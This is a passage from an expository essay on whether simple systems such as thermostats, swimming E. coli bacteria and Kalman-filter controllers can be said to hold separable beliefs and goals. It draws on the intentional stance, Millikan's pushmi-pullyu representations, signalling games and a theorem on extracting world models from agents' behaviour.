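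The observer has similar freedom in the values she attributes to the thermostat. Using Biehl and Virgo's definition, she can give it a reward of 1 for each step that starts at 19 or 21, minus a penalty for each step of heating, with each step's reward weighted at 90 per cent of the weight of the step before. With the beliefs from the original R, the thermostat's behaviour is optimal whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. She can therefore say that it hardly cares about fuel, or that it dislikes a step of heating as much as it likes starting a step at 19 or 21.

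These beliefs can be false, unlike anything in the spring. If someone opens a window and the room drops from 21 to 17 in one step, the contact closes, and the observer says that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is at 19. Once the window is shut, another step of heating makes the belief true. But the belief counts as false only according to R, which the observer chose.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues accept this but don't recommend taking the doorstop's belief seriously. They contrast it with a detective whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. A thermostat with two possible beliefs is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

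Although ψ and φ are different functions, the definitions do not fully separate beliefs from values. The observer can change the goal to "any temperature at all" and keep the same R, which leaves the beliefs as they were, but this alters only her description. Suppose we instead rewire the thermostat so that the heater runs when the contact is open. The sensor moves the contact exactly as before. With the original goal, the system can now stay in G only with its contact open and the room at 21, or at 19 and about to warm up. No temperature is paired with a closed contact any more, so ψ(closed) is the empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call an "absurd" belief because no state of the room could make it true. Changing only what the thermostat does has changed what it counts as believing, so some of SilasBarta's mixture remains even in a device with separate parts for sensing and acting.

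### Attribution from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what an observer can attribute to a system if she doesn't know its internal states, only how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. Like Dennett, whose intentional stance inspired the work, they treat attribution as the observer's choice. The observer describes an imaginary environment that includes a signal of success, which the system cannot see. The description fits if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible probability that success occurs at least once in that environment.

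Every system fits some description of this kind. For example, if the observer imagines a world in which success is impossible, no behaviour is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues show that a description can make a system's behaviour the only optimal one exactly when the system is deterministic. Random behaviour is a mixture of fixed courses of action, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those is too, so random behaviour can never be the only optimum.

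For a deterministic system, we can describe a world in which a coin toss decides at every step whether success occurs, until the system does something it would not really do, after which success is impossible. Any departure from its real behaviour loses the remaining chances of success, so its real behaviour is the only optimal one.

On this interpretation, the thermostat believes it will lose all chance of success unless it closes its contact below 20 degrees. The same trick produces the utility function that fits any object and the empty cost function that fits any control law. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. But the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour.

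Their account of how attributed beliefs change is more directly relevant to SilasBarta's question. In this framework, the observer updates the beliefs she attributes to the system on its latest input and action, as we might expect, but she must also assume that success has not happened yet, even if it has. They call this rule *value-laden filtering*.

In their example, an agent needs at least one success. Its first step may succeed, which puts it in situation X, or fail, which puts it in situation Y, and it cannot tell which it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y only action B would bring a success. Suppose the first step succeeds nine times in ten. If the agent plans to take A, its chance of at least one success is 90 per cent, and if it plans to take B, success is certain. It therefore takes B, as though it were sure of being in Y, even though ordinary updating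 makes it 90 per cent sure that it is in X.

People sometimes behave like this. A woman who is 90 per cent sure that she set her alarm may get out of bed and set it anyway. An observer going only by what she does could say that she believes it isn't set.

If the agent wanted as many successes as possible, it would take A, which averages 1.8 successes against 1 for B. Its evidence would be the same, but an observer who chose a belief to match its action would now attribute a different belief to it. The belief attributed under value-laden filtering therefore depends partly on what the agent wants.

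McGregor and colleagues also show that the observer can return to ordinary updating by rewriting the imaginary world so that success can occur only once. The agent is then 90 per cent sure that it is in X, where nothing it does matters any more, and it takes B because of the 10 per cent chance that it is not. Most of us would describe the woman with the alarm this way. But both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. In her case we can find out more by offering her a bet on whether the alarm was set, which gives her a different use for the same belief.

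Agents with limited memory may not fit even the value-laden rule. Suppose an absent-minded driver has to leave a road at the second of two identical exits, but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He will leave too early if he always turns off, and miss his exit if he never does. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. McGregor and colleagues found that in a puzzle of this kind, no attribution to the driver updates by value-laden filtering.

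### Does universal attribution make belief empty?

If doorstops have beliefs and every system has a goal, then having beliefs and goals doesn't seem to distinguish one thing from another, at least if all we mean is that *some* attribution fits. Every stable system has a goal in that sense, just as it has a Lyapunov function.

But once the observer has fixed a description of the room, she has much less freedom in choosing which goal to attribute to the thermostat. With three temperatures, there are seven possible goals that concern temperature alone, one for each non-empty set of temperatures that she might count as good. The thermostat is a good regulator for only two of them, "19 or 21" and "any temperature at all". Its goal cannot be "21", because it lets the room cool to 19, or "17 or 19", because it then heats the room to 21. These facts about the thermostat and the room do not depend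 on who is watching. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that the observer chooses an interpretation, but that the patterns that make it possible are real.

But these limits hold only if she describes the room correctly, which the definitions don't require. Suppose she attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is always at 21 and the goal that it should be. Under that belief, a reading below 20 is impossible. When one comes anyway, the consistency condition allows any new belief, including the old one. The thermostat can therefore count as consistently believing that the room is always warm, even though every other reading is below 20. We would think a person who ignored a thermometer this way was very unreasonable. Virgo and colleagues (2021) mentioned a possible stricter condition that would keep beliefs meaningful after such surprises, and without one the dynamics rule out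 rather few of the beliefs and goals she could attribute.

Consistency therefore seems a reasonable minimum requirement for an attribution, but far too weak to justify one. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, although Dennett's main point was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework also does not capture how an agent thinks. Someone can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, but the framework treats these as the same belief.

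An observer who knew how a system pursued many different goals could narrow down its model further. Virgo and colleagues suggest two other ways to limit her choices. One is to score attributions numerically, so that some rank above others. The other is to take the good set from biology, perhaps by counting every state in which the system still exists as good. This might work for an organism, which dies if it regulates itself badly enough, but a thermostat still exists when the room is freezing.

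## A swimming bacterium

Biologists can explain almost molecule by molecule how *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, finds food.

The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*, which typically lasts about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, roughly random direction. The cell cannot steer, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so runs in good directions last longer than runs in bad ones, and over many runs it drifts towards the food. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

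Receptors on the cell's surface bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which supplies phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. As *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, CheY that carries phosphate acts on the motors and makes the cell tumble. Attractants make CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

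When experimenters add attractant evenly to the water, the cells tumble less, but only temporarily. *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a set of notes on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, gives a drop from about one tumble a second to one every ten seconds, followed by a return to the old rate. This return, called *adaptation*, takes a few seconds for small changes and about ten minutes for a large dose of aspartate, according to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*. Without adaptation, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble, whichever way it was going.

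### Methylation as a memory

Adaptation depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors. An enzyme called CheR adds them, mainly to inactive receptors, and another called CheB removes them, mainly from active ones. Methyl groups make a receptor more active. When attractant makes the receptors less active, they gain methyl groups until their activity returns to its original level.

A simplified model shows what the methyl groups store. Let L be the concentration of attractant (on a suitable scale), m the level of methylation, and a the receptors' activity above or below its resting level. Activity adjusts quickly and methylation slowly:

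a = αm − βL

m′ = −a/τ,

where α, β and τ are positive constants. *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop* uses a version with random noise. Now let M = αm/β, which is the concentration that the present methylation would exactly cancel. The equations become

a = β(M − L)

M′ = (L − M)/T, with T = τ/α.

In the last equation, M is a running average of past concentrations that gives the most weight to recent moments and almost none to moments much older than T. Activity is proportional to the difference between this average and the current concentration, so it is high when the water was better a short time ago.

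Suppose the concentration jumps from 10 to 20 everywhere at once.

| Time | Concentration L | Running average M | M − L | Tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the jump | 10 | 10 | 0 | usual rate |
| just after | 20 | 10 | −10 | much less |
| T later | 20 | 16.3 | −3.7 | somewhat less |
| much later | 20 | 20 | 0 | usual rate |

This comparison of present with past is also *integral feedback*, in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors. If we treat the resting activity as the set point, a is the error, and m′ = −a/τ makes methylation the running total of that error with its sign reversed. Quanta Magazine (2019) contrasts this with proportional feedback, which responds to the size of the present error. Watt's governor works proportionally, so some error must persist to hold the valve in its new position. An integral controller can keep its correction after the error has gone.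 In the model, methylation stops changing only when a = 0, whatever the concentration and the values of α, β and τ.

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified this structure in a more detailed model by Barkai and Leibler. They argued that a cell needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly even when the amounts of its proteins vary. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests that perfect adaptation may be a by-product of a reliable way of comparing concentrations over time.

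Experiments support the model within limits. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins and found that the cells' adaptation time and steady behaviour changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains why precision should be unaffected. As receptors become more active, they gain methyl groups more slowly and lose them faster. The two rates are equal at only one level of activity, and since neither depends directly on the attractant, that level is the same at every concentration. The amounts of the enzymes determine that level. However, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises. Adaptation to the amino acid serine is also well known to be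 imprecise.

The resting activity is a set point in the engineer's sense, but it is a poor candidate for what the bacterium values. A cell in still water with no food is exactly at the set point, while a cell swimming steadily towards food is away from it, because the running average lags behind the rising concentration. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that a cell's own turns affect what it senses next, which can keep its sensors away from their resting state. The set point keeps the receptors sensitive over a wide range of concentrations. If the cell has a goal, we have to look for it in how the motors respond to the receptors' activity.

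Unlike the force of the spring, the running average can also be out of date. Suppose T is 4 seconds, and a cell that has been swimming up a steady gradient tumbles and heads straight back down. For the next 2.8 seconds (T ln 2), the average is still below the present concentration, so the cell tumbles less than usual even though conditions are getting worse. A shorter memory would catch up sooner but filter out less of the random noise, which is a familiar trade-off in optimal estimation.

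### Describing and directing at once

The cell stores the past and senses the present with separate parts, but comparing the two produces a single signal. An observer could translate a high level of phosphate-carrying CheY as "things are getting worse" or as "tumble". The receptors combine the effects of different chemicals, so nothing at the motor distinguishes a drop in aspartate from a rise in a harmful chemical.

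Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argued that many simple signals both describe and direct. She named them after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books that faces both ways. Her main example is a hen's food call. The call brings the chicks to the hen, so it directs them to come and eat. It benefits them only if there is food, so it also describes food as present. She assumed that the call leads straight to the action, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

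Millikan considered such a signal more primitive than a belief and a desire joined together. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, which takes at least a simple form of practical reasoning. She therefore expected separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later than states that do both jobs. She also thought that some mixed states survive in human beings, probably including intentions. If you intend to go to Leeds on Friday, the intention directs you to go and also describes your Friday well enough for you to refuse other invitations.

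SilasBarta's phrase "fully-mixed" therefore fits the bacterium better than it fits his spring, provided the signal describes something. It can do that only if it can be wrong, and Millikan explains error through *proper function*, which is roughly what things of a given type did in the past that explains why there are more of them now. The function of the blink reflex is to keep objects out of the eye, even if most blinks are unnecessary, because the few useful ones explain why animals still have the reflex. A thing can also fail to perform its function, and Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that some devices cannot perform theirs at all.

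On her account, a signal is directive if its function is to guide its user to bring about a certain result. It is descriptive if some condition must hold for the user to succeed in the way that earlier users did. The motors are the users of CheY's signal. Long runs helped the cell's ancestors when the direction they were swimming in was better than the alternatives, so a low level of phosphate on CheY means roughly "this way is better" and also "keep going". When an experimenter adds aspartate evenly to the water, "this way is better" is false. The concentration has risen, but no direction is better than any other, and the cell's longer runs don't take it anywhere better.

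Focusing on the user of a signal helps when comparing species. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, CheY carrying phosphate prolongs runs instead of causing tumbles. If we judge the molecule's meaning by how the motors respond to it, it has opposite meanings in the two species, a difference we would miss if we considered the molecule alone.

Unlike the bacterium, SilasBarta's mass and spring have no ancestors whose success explains why they exist, because they are an equation. A real car spring does have a function, since factories keep making springs of a type that has worked, and a cracked one can fail to do its job. But having a function is not enough to make something a representation. Nothing in the car was selected to use the spring's force as a guide to the wheel's position, so the force has no user to mislead. On Millikan's account, the spring therefore has no beliefs, and not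 even the mixed kind of state found in the bacterium.

The bacterium is also a stronger candidate for having beliefs than the thermostat in one respect, since natural selection, rather than a designer's purposes, explains why its receptors control its motors. Dretske would still not call the signal a belief, because he thought beliefs depend on the animal's own learning.

One objection is that Millikan's definitions may include too much. If a description must have a user whose actions it helps, perhaps every description also directs its user, and there is no special category of signals that do both. A reasonable reply is that a belief can help with many different actions, while the signal from CheY has only one use. Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet, which can help someone keep dry or work out whether a friend has returned it.

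The lack of any other use makes it hard to separate belief from value. A mutant whose motors responded to CheY the wrong way round would swim away from aspartate. We could say that it dislikes aspartate, or that it likes aspartate but mistakes every improvement for a decline. As with the two thermostats, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Millikan's account gives us a reason to say that the motors are malfunctioning, but no way to decide whether the fault is in a belief or a desire, because the mutant doesn't have the two separately.

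We can still change the memory and the action independently. A cell without CheY cannot tumble normally, but its receptors can go on gaining and losing methyl groups. The cell therefore separates a record of the past from a response, which is more separation than the spring has. But nothing in the cell stores a goal that we could change while keeping the record and the response rule the same.

### Swimming towards useless sugar

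In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Ordinary cells also swam towards fucose, a similar sugar that they cannot use. These look like clear cases of error, because the cell's signals mean that conditions are better in that direction, but the cell gets no food from the sugar.

The experiments show that these cells respond to the molecule itself, not to any benefit they get from it. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the receptors were selected for, which the experiments cannot show. We could instead take the signal to mean only "more molecules that fit this receptor", which would be true of fucose. Millikan would answer that fitting the receptor does not itself feed a bacterium, so it cannot explain why bacteria with these receptors multiplied. This seems right, but it relies on evidence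 about evolution as well as swimming.

*Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, a review, reports that the strongest attractants within a chemical class tend to be the compounds that bacteria prefer to consume. Bacteria that acquired the ability to metabolise certain pollutants also seem to have evolved chemotaxis towards them. However, *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* found that the attraction of the plant pathogen *Pseudomonas syringae* to four small acids only partly matched their use as nutrients. It notes that bacteria also swim towards chemicals they cannot metabolise but that signal a host or a suitable environment. A bacterium that follows such a chemical to a leaf has not made a mistake, so galactose and fucose are better test cases than an arbitrary indigestible attractant.

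The mutant complicates the verdict. Its receptors and motors work exactly as they did in its ancestors, and galactose is present. If the signal is false, it is false because of a fault in the cell's metabolism.

Not all bacteria can be fooled in this way. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* describes *Azospirillum brasilense*, another soil bacterium, whose attraction to a chemical depends on metabolising it. It is not attracted to versions of an attractant that it cannot metabolise. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that one but not towards the others. If it already has another chemical to metabolise, it ignores all the attractants studied. This resembles an animal losing interest in food after a meal, but the well-fed cell may simply not register the attractant as an improvement. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show that it still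 stores a fact about food but desires food less. There is evidence of metabolism-dependent chemotaxis in *E. coli* too, so the contrast between the species is not absolute.

Attributing content to the signal adds to the chemical account by explaining why receptors for nutrients are common and by grouping *E. coli* with *B. subtilis*, whose motor works in the opposite way. But it doesn't help predict what a cell will do next. Someone who expected *E. coli* to seek food would mispredict its response to fucose, but knowing which molecules its receptors bind would give the correct prediction.

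### Fodor on single cells

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on mental representations, but he denied that single-celled organisms have any. Critics had objected that if organisms have such representations, there is no principled reason to deny them to paper clips. Fodor answered this objection in a 1986 paper about paramecia, single-celled organisms that live in ponds, and *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) sets out his answer.

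Fodor distinguished properties that figure in laws of nature from properties that do not. Brightness and the concentration of aspartate are lawful properties in this sense, but being a crumpled shirt is not, since no law of physics or physiology is about crumpled shirts. If a creature responds only to lawful properties, a law connecting the stimulus to the behaviour can explain what it does. But Fodor thought we can explain how people pick out crumpled shirts only by supposing that they represent something *as* a crumpled shirt. Adler's results suggest that *E. coli*, like a paramecium, responds only to lawful properties. Its receptors respond to the shape of a molecule because they cannot detect whether the molecule is food for the cell.

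One reply is that people detect shirts by lawful means too. Light from the shirt affects the eye, and the eye affects the brain. If a lawful explanation makes representation unnecessary in the paramecium, a detailed enough lawful explanation would make it unnecessary in the person. Fodor could respond that the explanation would be different for each shirt and each kind of lighting, and would miss what all the cases have in common. That is a good response, but it changes the criterion to whether many different stimuli can produce the same internal state, which is a matter of degree. *E. coli* meets this criterion to a very modest degree, since a gain of aspartate and a loss of a repellent can have the same effect on CheY. Silvers also thought the distinction failed to settle the matter, because Fodor's arguments for it have counterexamples.

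### When a signal describes and when it directs

Philosophers have tried to define the difference between describing and directing precisely by using *signalling games*, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the simplest game, a sender observes which of two states the world is in and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Each act is right in one state, and both players gain when the receiver chooses correctly. If they coordinate perfectly, each message goes with one state and one act. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) argues that nothing in this game makes a message a description or a command. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) likewise says that the game's messages look like hybrids of the two. CheY's signal seems to be a hybrid of this sort,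 with the receptors as sender and the motors as receiver.

Lewis distinguished descriptions from commands by who has to deliberate. A message is a description if the receiver must work out what to do, and a command if the sender has already done so. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output as deliberation, and he applies the distinction to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. After the snake call, monkeys stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so the call is more like a description. After the leopard call, they run straight up a tree, so it is more like a command. By this standard CheY's signal is a command, because the receptors compare past and present and the motors merely respond. Huttegger thinks signals are connected more or less directly to the world or to behaviour, so there could be many cases between the bacterium and the monkey.

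*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) explains a different criterion, proposed by Kevin Zollman in 2011, which distinguishes descriptions from commands by the information they carry. In Zollman's game, two receivers must do different things, and the state determines which receiver does which. The sender can send both the same message and let each respond in its own way. The message then carries 1 bit about the state and, averaged over the receivers, none about the act, so it is a description. The sender can instead send them different messages, each of which always produces the same act in whichever receiver gets it. Each message then carries 1 bit about the act and none about the state, so it is a command. CheY's signal fits neither case because it carries information about both the state and the act.

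The activity of the receptors has two effects. High activity puts phosphate on CheY, which makes the cell tumble, and on CheB, which then removes methyl groups faster. In an idealised case where high and low activity are equally common and we pick one of the two effects at random, there are four equally likely results, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the activity removes only 1 bit, because it fully determines the cell's state but not which effect we will find. The activity therefore counts as a description by Zollman's standard. That standard seems too easy to meet, because each effect is still automatic. Having several uses makes a signal more like a belief only if the uses can vary with what the organism needs.

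In Chen's own model, each message has two parts. One part gives a fact, and the other indicates whether the receiver can choose the right act from that fact alone or must combine it with something it observes for itself. Chen treats the message as a command in the first case and as a description in the second. In computer simulations, players who started with no agreed meanings sometimes learned to use the two parts this way. CheY's signal is a command by this standard too, because the motor has no other information about the cell's surroundings to combine with the signal.

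## A controller that estimates before it acts

Engineers often build controllers in two parts. An estimator works out the state of the system being controlled from noisy measurements, and a separate rule turns the estimate into an action. This looks like the division that the bacterium lacks, because the estimate is supposed to fit the world and the rule serves a goal.

Take a survey raft that should stay above one point on a lake bed. Wind pushes it at random along a line, a satellite receiver reports its position once a minute, and a motor moves it back. Let x(t) be its distance from the point in metres at minute t, y(t) the receiver's reading, and u(t) the distance that the motor then moves it:

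x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

Here w is the effect of the wind and v is the receiver's error. They are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero. The variance of v is V, and the variance of w is 1, so the wind typically moves the raft about a metre a minute. The owner wants to minimize the average of x² + Ru², where R sets how heavily motor use counts.

The estimator, a *Kalman filter*, first predicts the raft's position from its last estimate and the motor's last movement. It then moves part of the way from this prediction to the new reading. If e(t) is the estimate,

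prediction = e(t−1) + u(t−1)

e(t) = prediction + L × (y(t) − prediction).

The *filter gain* L is near 1 when the reading is much more reliable than the prediction, and near 0 when it is much less reliable. The second part of the controller is the rule u(t) = −K e(t). A *control gain* K of 1 would move the raft all the way back to its target position, but a smaller gain uses less fuel.

To find the best L, let P be the variance of the error in the prediction. The best weight for the reading is L = P/(P + V), which leaves an error variance of PV/(P + V), and the wind then adds 1. Once P has settled down,

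P = 1 + PV/(P + V).

To find the best K, ignore the noise and suppose that the lowest total cost still to come from position x is Sx². Moving by u costs Ru² now and leaves S(x + u)² to come. The sum is lowest when u = −Kx, with K = S/(S + R), and it then equals x² times SR/(S + R). Adding the cost of the present displacement gives

S = 1 + SR/(S + R).

This is the equation for P with R in place of V. The two equations simplify to P² = P + V and S² = S + R, and the gains are L = 1/P and K = 1/S.

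| Sensor-noise variance V | Action cost R | Filter gain L | Control gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.390 |

The number 0.618 is the golden ratio minus one. In *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010) solved the control half of such problems with generalised Fibonacci numbers. They also report an earlier finding that the golden ratio appears in the filter when the two noises have equal variance.

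### The separation principle

A worse receiver changes only the filter gain, while more expensive fuel changes only the control gain. This is an example of the *separation principle*. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) calls it one of the most fundamental principles of feedback theory. In its basic form, the principle applies to linear plants with quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The best controller for such a plant multiplies the Kalman filter's estimate by the gain that would be best if the state were known exactly.

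For the raft we can see why this works. Let d(t) = x(t) − e(t) be the error in the estimate. Substituting the equations above gives

d(t) = (1 − L)(d(t−1) + w(t−1)) − L v(t).

The motor's movement u has dropped out because it is known and the filter allows for it. Moving the raft differently therefore cannot improve the estimate of its position, so the only reason to move it is to reduce the cost. If running the motor shook the receiver and made its readings worse, the best way to use the motor would also depend on how it affected the readings.

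The general result is harder to prove than the result for the raft. Georgiou and Lindquist explain that in continuous time a nonlinear controller might conceivably extract more information from the measurements than a linear one. Early writers often assumed without proof that it couldn't. Georgiou and Lindquist proved the principle for feedback loops that have a unique solution for every possible run of the noise. Their proof also covers some noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, such as random jumps, if a more general estimate replaces the Kalman filter's.

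The raft's controller also passes the test that the thermostat and the governor failed. If the receiver cuts out for five minutes, the filter can set L to 0 and keep predicting, so the motor keeps moving the raft back from its last estimated position. The filter cannot allow for gusts during those minutes, so its estimate gradually becomes less accurate. The estimate can therefore be false, and the next reading can correct it without anyone changing the goal.

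### Two controllers that behave alike

From outside, this separation can be invisible. Substituting the rule for the motor into the filter gives

e(t) = (1 − L)(1 − K) e(t−1) + L y(t).

Since u(t) = −K e(t), we can multiply through by −K to get the motor's movements directly from the readings:

u(t) = (1 − L)(1 − K) u(t−1) − KL y(t).

Swapping K and L doesn't change this equation, so a controller designed for a poor receiver (V = 4, R = 1) moves the raft exactly as one designed for costly fuel does (V = 1, R = 4). Suppose both start with an estimate of zero and an idle motor, and receive readings of 10, 6 and −3 metres.

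| Reading | Estimate, poor-receiver design | Estimate, costly-fuel design | Motor's movement, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.90 | 6.18 | −2.41 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 5.15 | −2.01 |
| −3 | −0.41 | −0.66 | +0.26 |

After the first reading, one controller estimates 3.90 metres and corrects most of it, while the other estimates 6.18 metres and corrects less than half. An observer who saw only the readings and the movements could never tell the two controllers apart.

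She could still use the equation for u to find the product KL and then the sum K + L, which together give the values of the two gains but not which is K and which is L. One gain sets how quickly the raft's displacements die away and the other how quickly errors in the estimate do, and she can measure both rates without being able to tell them apart. This ambiguity is much smaller than the one for the spring, where inverse optimal control gave different costs for each way of dividing controller from plant. But narrowing it this far depends on her assuming that the device is an optimal controller of this kind and that she knows how the raft responds to the motor.

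Because of this ambiguity, errors can also cancel. Suppose the receiver is poor and fuel is cheap, but the engineer installs the controller designed for a good receiver and costly fuel. It gives every reading too much weight and uses the motor too little for the position it estimates. The raft still stays as close to its point, and uses as little fuel, as it would under the best possible controller.

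### Telling them apart

The observer may be unable to identify the controller even by opening the device. Suppose she finds one stored number, 3.90, and two instructions: multiply the old number by 0.233 and add 0.390 times the reading, then move the raft by −0.618 times the result. She could take 3.90 to be the estimated position in metres, or she could suppose that each unit of the stored number stands for 1.58 metres, so that the estimate is 6.18 metres. On the second reading, the instructions describe the costly-fuel controller equally well. An engineer could also program the equation for u directly. The device would then store only its last movement, with no number for the estimate and no separate gains, so changing the 0.241 in KL y(t) would not be a change to the filter or the motor rule in particular.

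The parts are easier to identify if the device carries out the filter's steps separately. When it subtracts its prediction from the receiver's reading, the two numbers must be in the same units, so the observer can work out how to read the estimate. It would also help if the device used the estimate to mark the raft's position on a map, which would then show 3.90 or 6.18 metres.

Another method is to change the goal and see what stays the same. Suppose the owner tells both controllers that fuel is now free. With R = 0 the best control gain is 1, and the equation for u reduces to

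u(t) = −L y(t).

After a reading of 10, the poor-receiver controller now moves the raft 3.90 metres and the costly-fuel controller moves it 6.18 metres, so their behaviour reveals their previously hidden estimates.

This works only if changing the goal does not change the filter, which is what the observer wanted to find out. She can test this by changing the goal again. If R becomes 12, the best control gain is 0.25, and with L still at 0.390 the equation should be u(t) = 0.457 u(t−1) − 0.098 y(t). If one value of L explains the behaviour under every goal, she has good evidence that the device separates its estimate from its goal. The device programmed with the single equation for u would fail this test, because it has no way to respond to the news about fuel.

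Psychologists face the same problem with people. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed an experiment in which three people used a computer mouse to follow a randomly moving blob. A person may lag behind because she can't see the blob well or because moving the mouse takes effort. An analysis that fits only a Kalman filter must attribute the whole lag to her eyesight. Straub and Rothkopf added variability in the hand's movements, a penalty for effort, and the person's beliefs about how the blob moves, which may be mistaken.

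They compared the results with a separate test in which the same people judged the positions of similar blobs without tracking them. In the five conditions where the blob was easier to see, the filter alone gave a perceptual uncertainty 3.46 times as large as the separate test did, and the fuller model gave 2.39 times. (The original figures were 1.73 and 1.20, but *Correction* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) reports that the code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided.) If the separate test is the right standard, the fuller model removed less than half of the filter's overestimate of perceptual uncertainty.

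Their analysis also relied on something like the test for the raft. They let perceptual uncertainty differ between six sizes of blob but assumed the same penalty on effort for all of them. The assumption is reasonable, though they suggest it may fail for the hardest blobs to see, since people might give up following them.

### Extracting a model from what an agent does

If observing a controller under several goals can reveal its estimate, observing an agent under many more goals might reveal everything it has learned about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They define a *world model* as an approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

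Richens and colleagues consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always observe the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent is deterministic and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. They assume that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

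To extract the model, we offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky button works. We give the agent the goal of either pulling the red lever and then having the button work at most k times in ten presses, or pulling the blue lever and then having it work more than k times. A competent agent pulls the lever for the more likely outcome. If the button works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The best possible agent therefore pulls the blue lever when k is 6 and the red one when k is 7, and from this switch we can infer that the button works about seven times in ten.

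Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model. If p is a true probability, the theorem guarantees an estimate with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals give a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails at them. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities, even if it is optimal.

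A simplified version of the method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained with varying amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so none met the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, though the evidence is limited to one kind of small, artificial environment.

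Some of the theorem's assumptions seem unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that cannot observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random. For partly random agents in a fully observed environment, the result requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

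The theorem adds a third way to work out one feature of an agent from two others. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do. Inverse optimal control uses behaviour and a model to work out the goal. Richens and colleagues use behaviour and known goals to work out the model. The raft's observer can likewise find either the filter gain or the control gain if she knows the other. Because the theorem requires known goals, it doesn't let anyone work out both beliefs and values from behaviour alone.

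It also recovers the *true* probabilities, because it assumes the agent succeeds in its actual environment. It therefore cannot show that an agent has false beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model even if that model is wrong, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts nearly optimally according to it.

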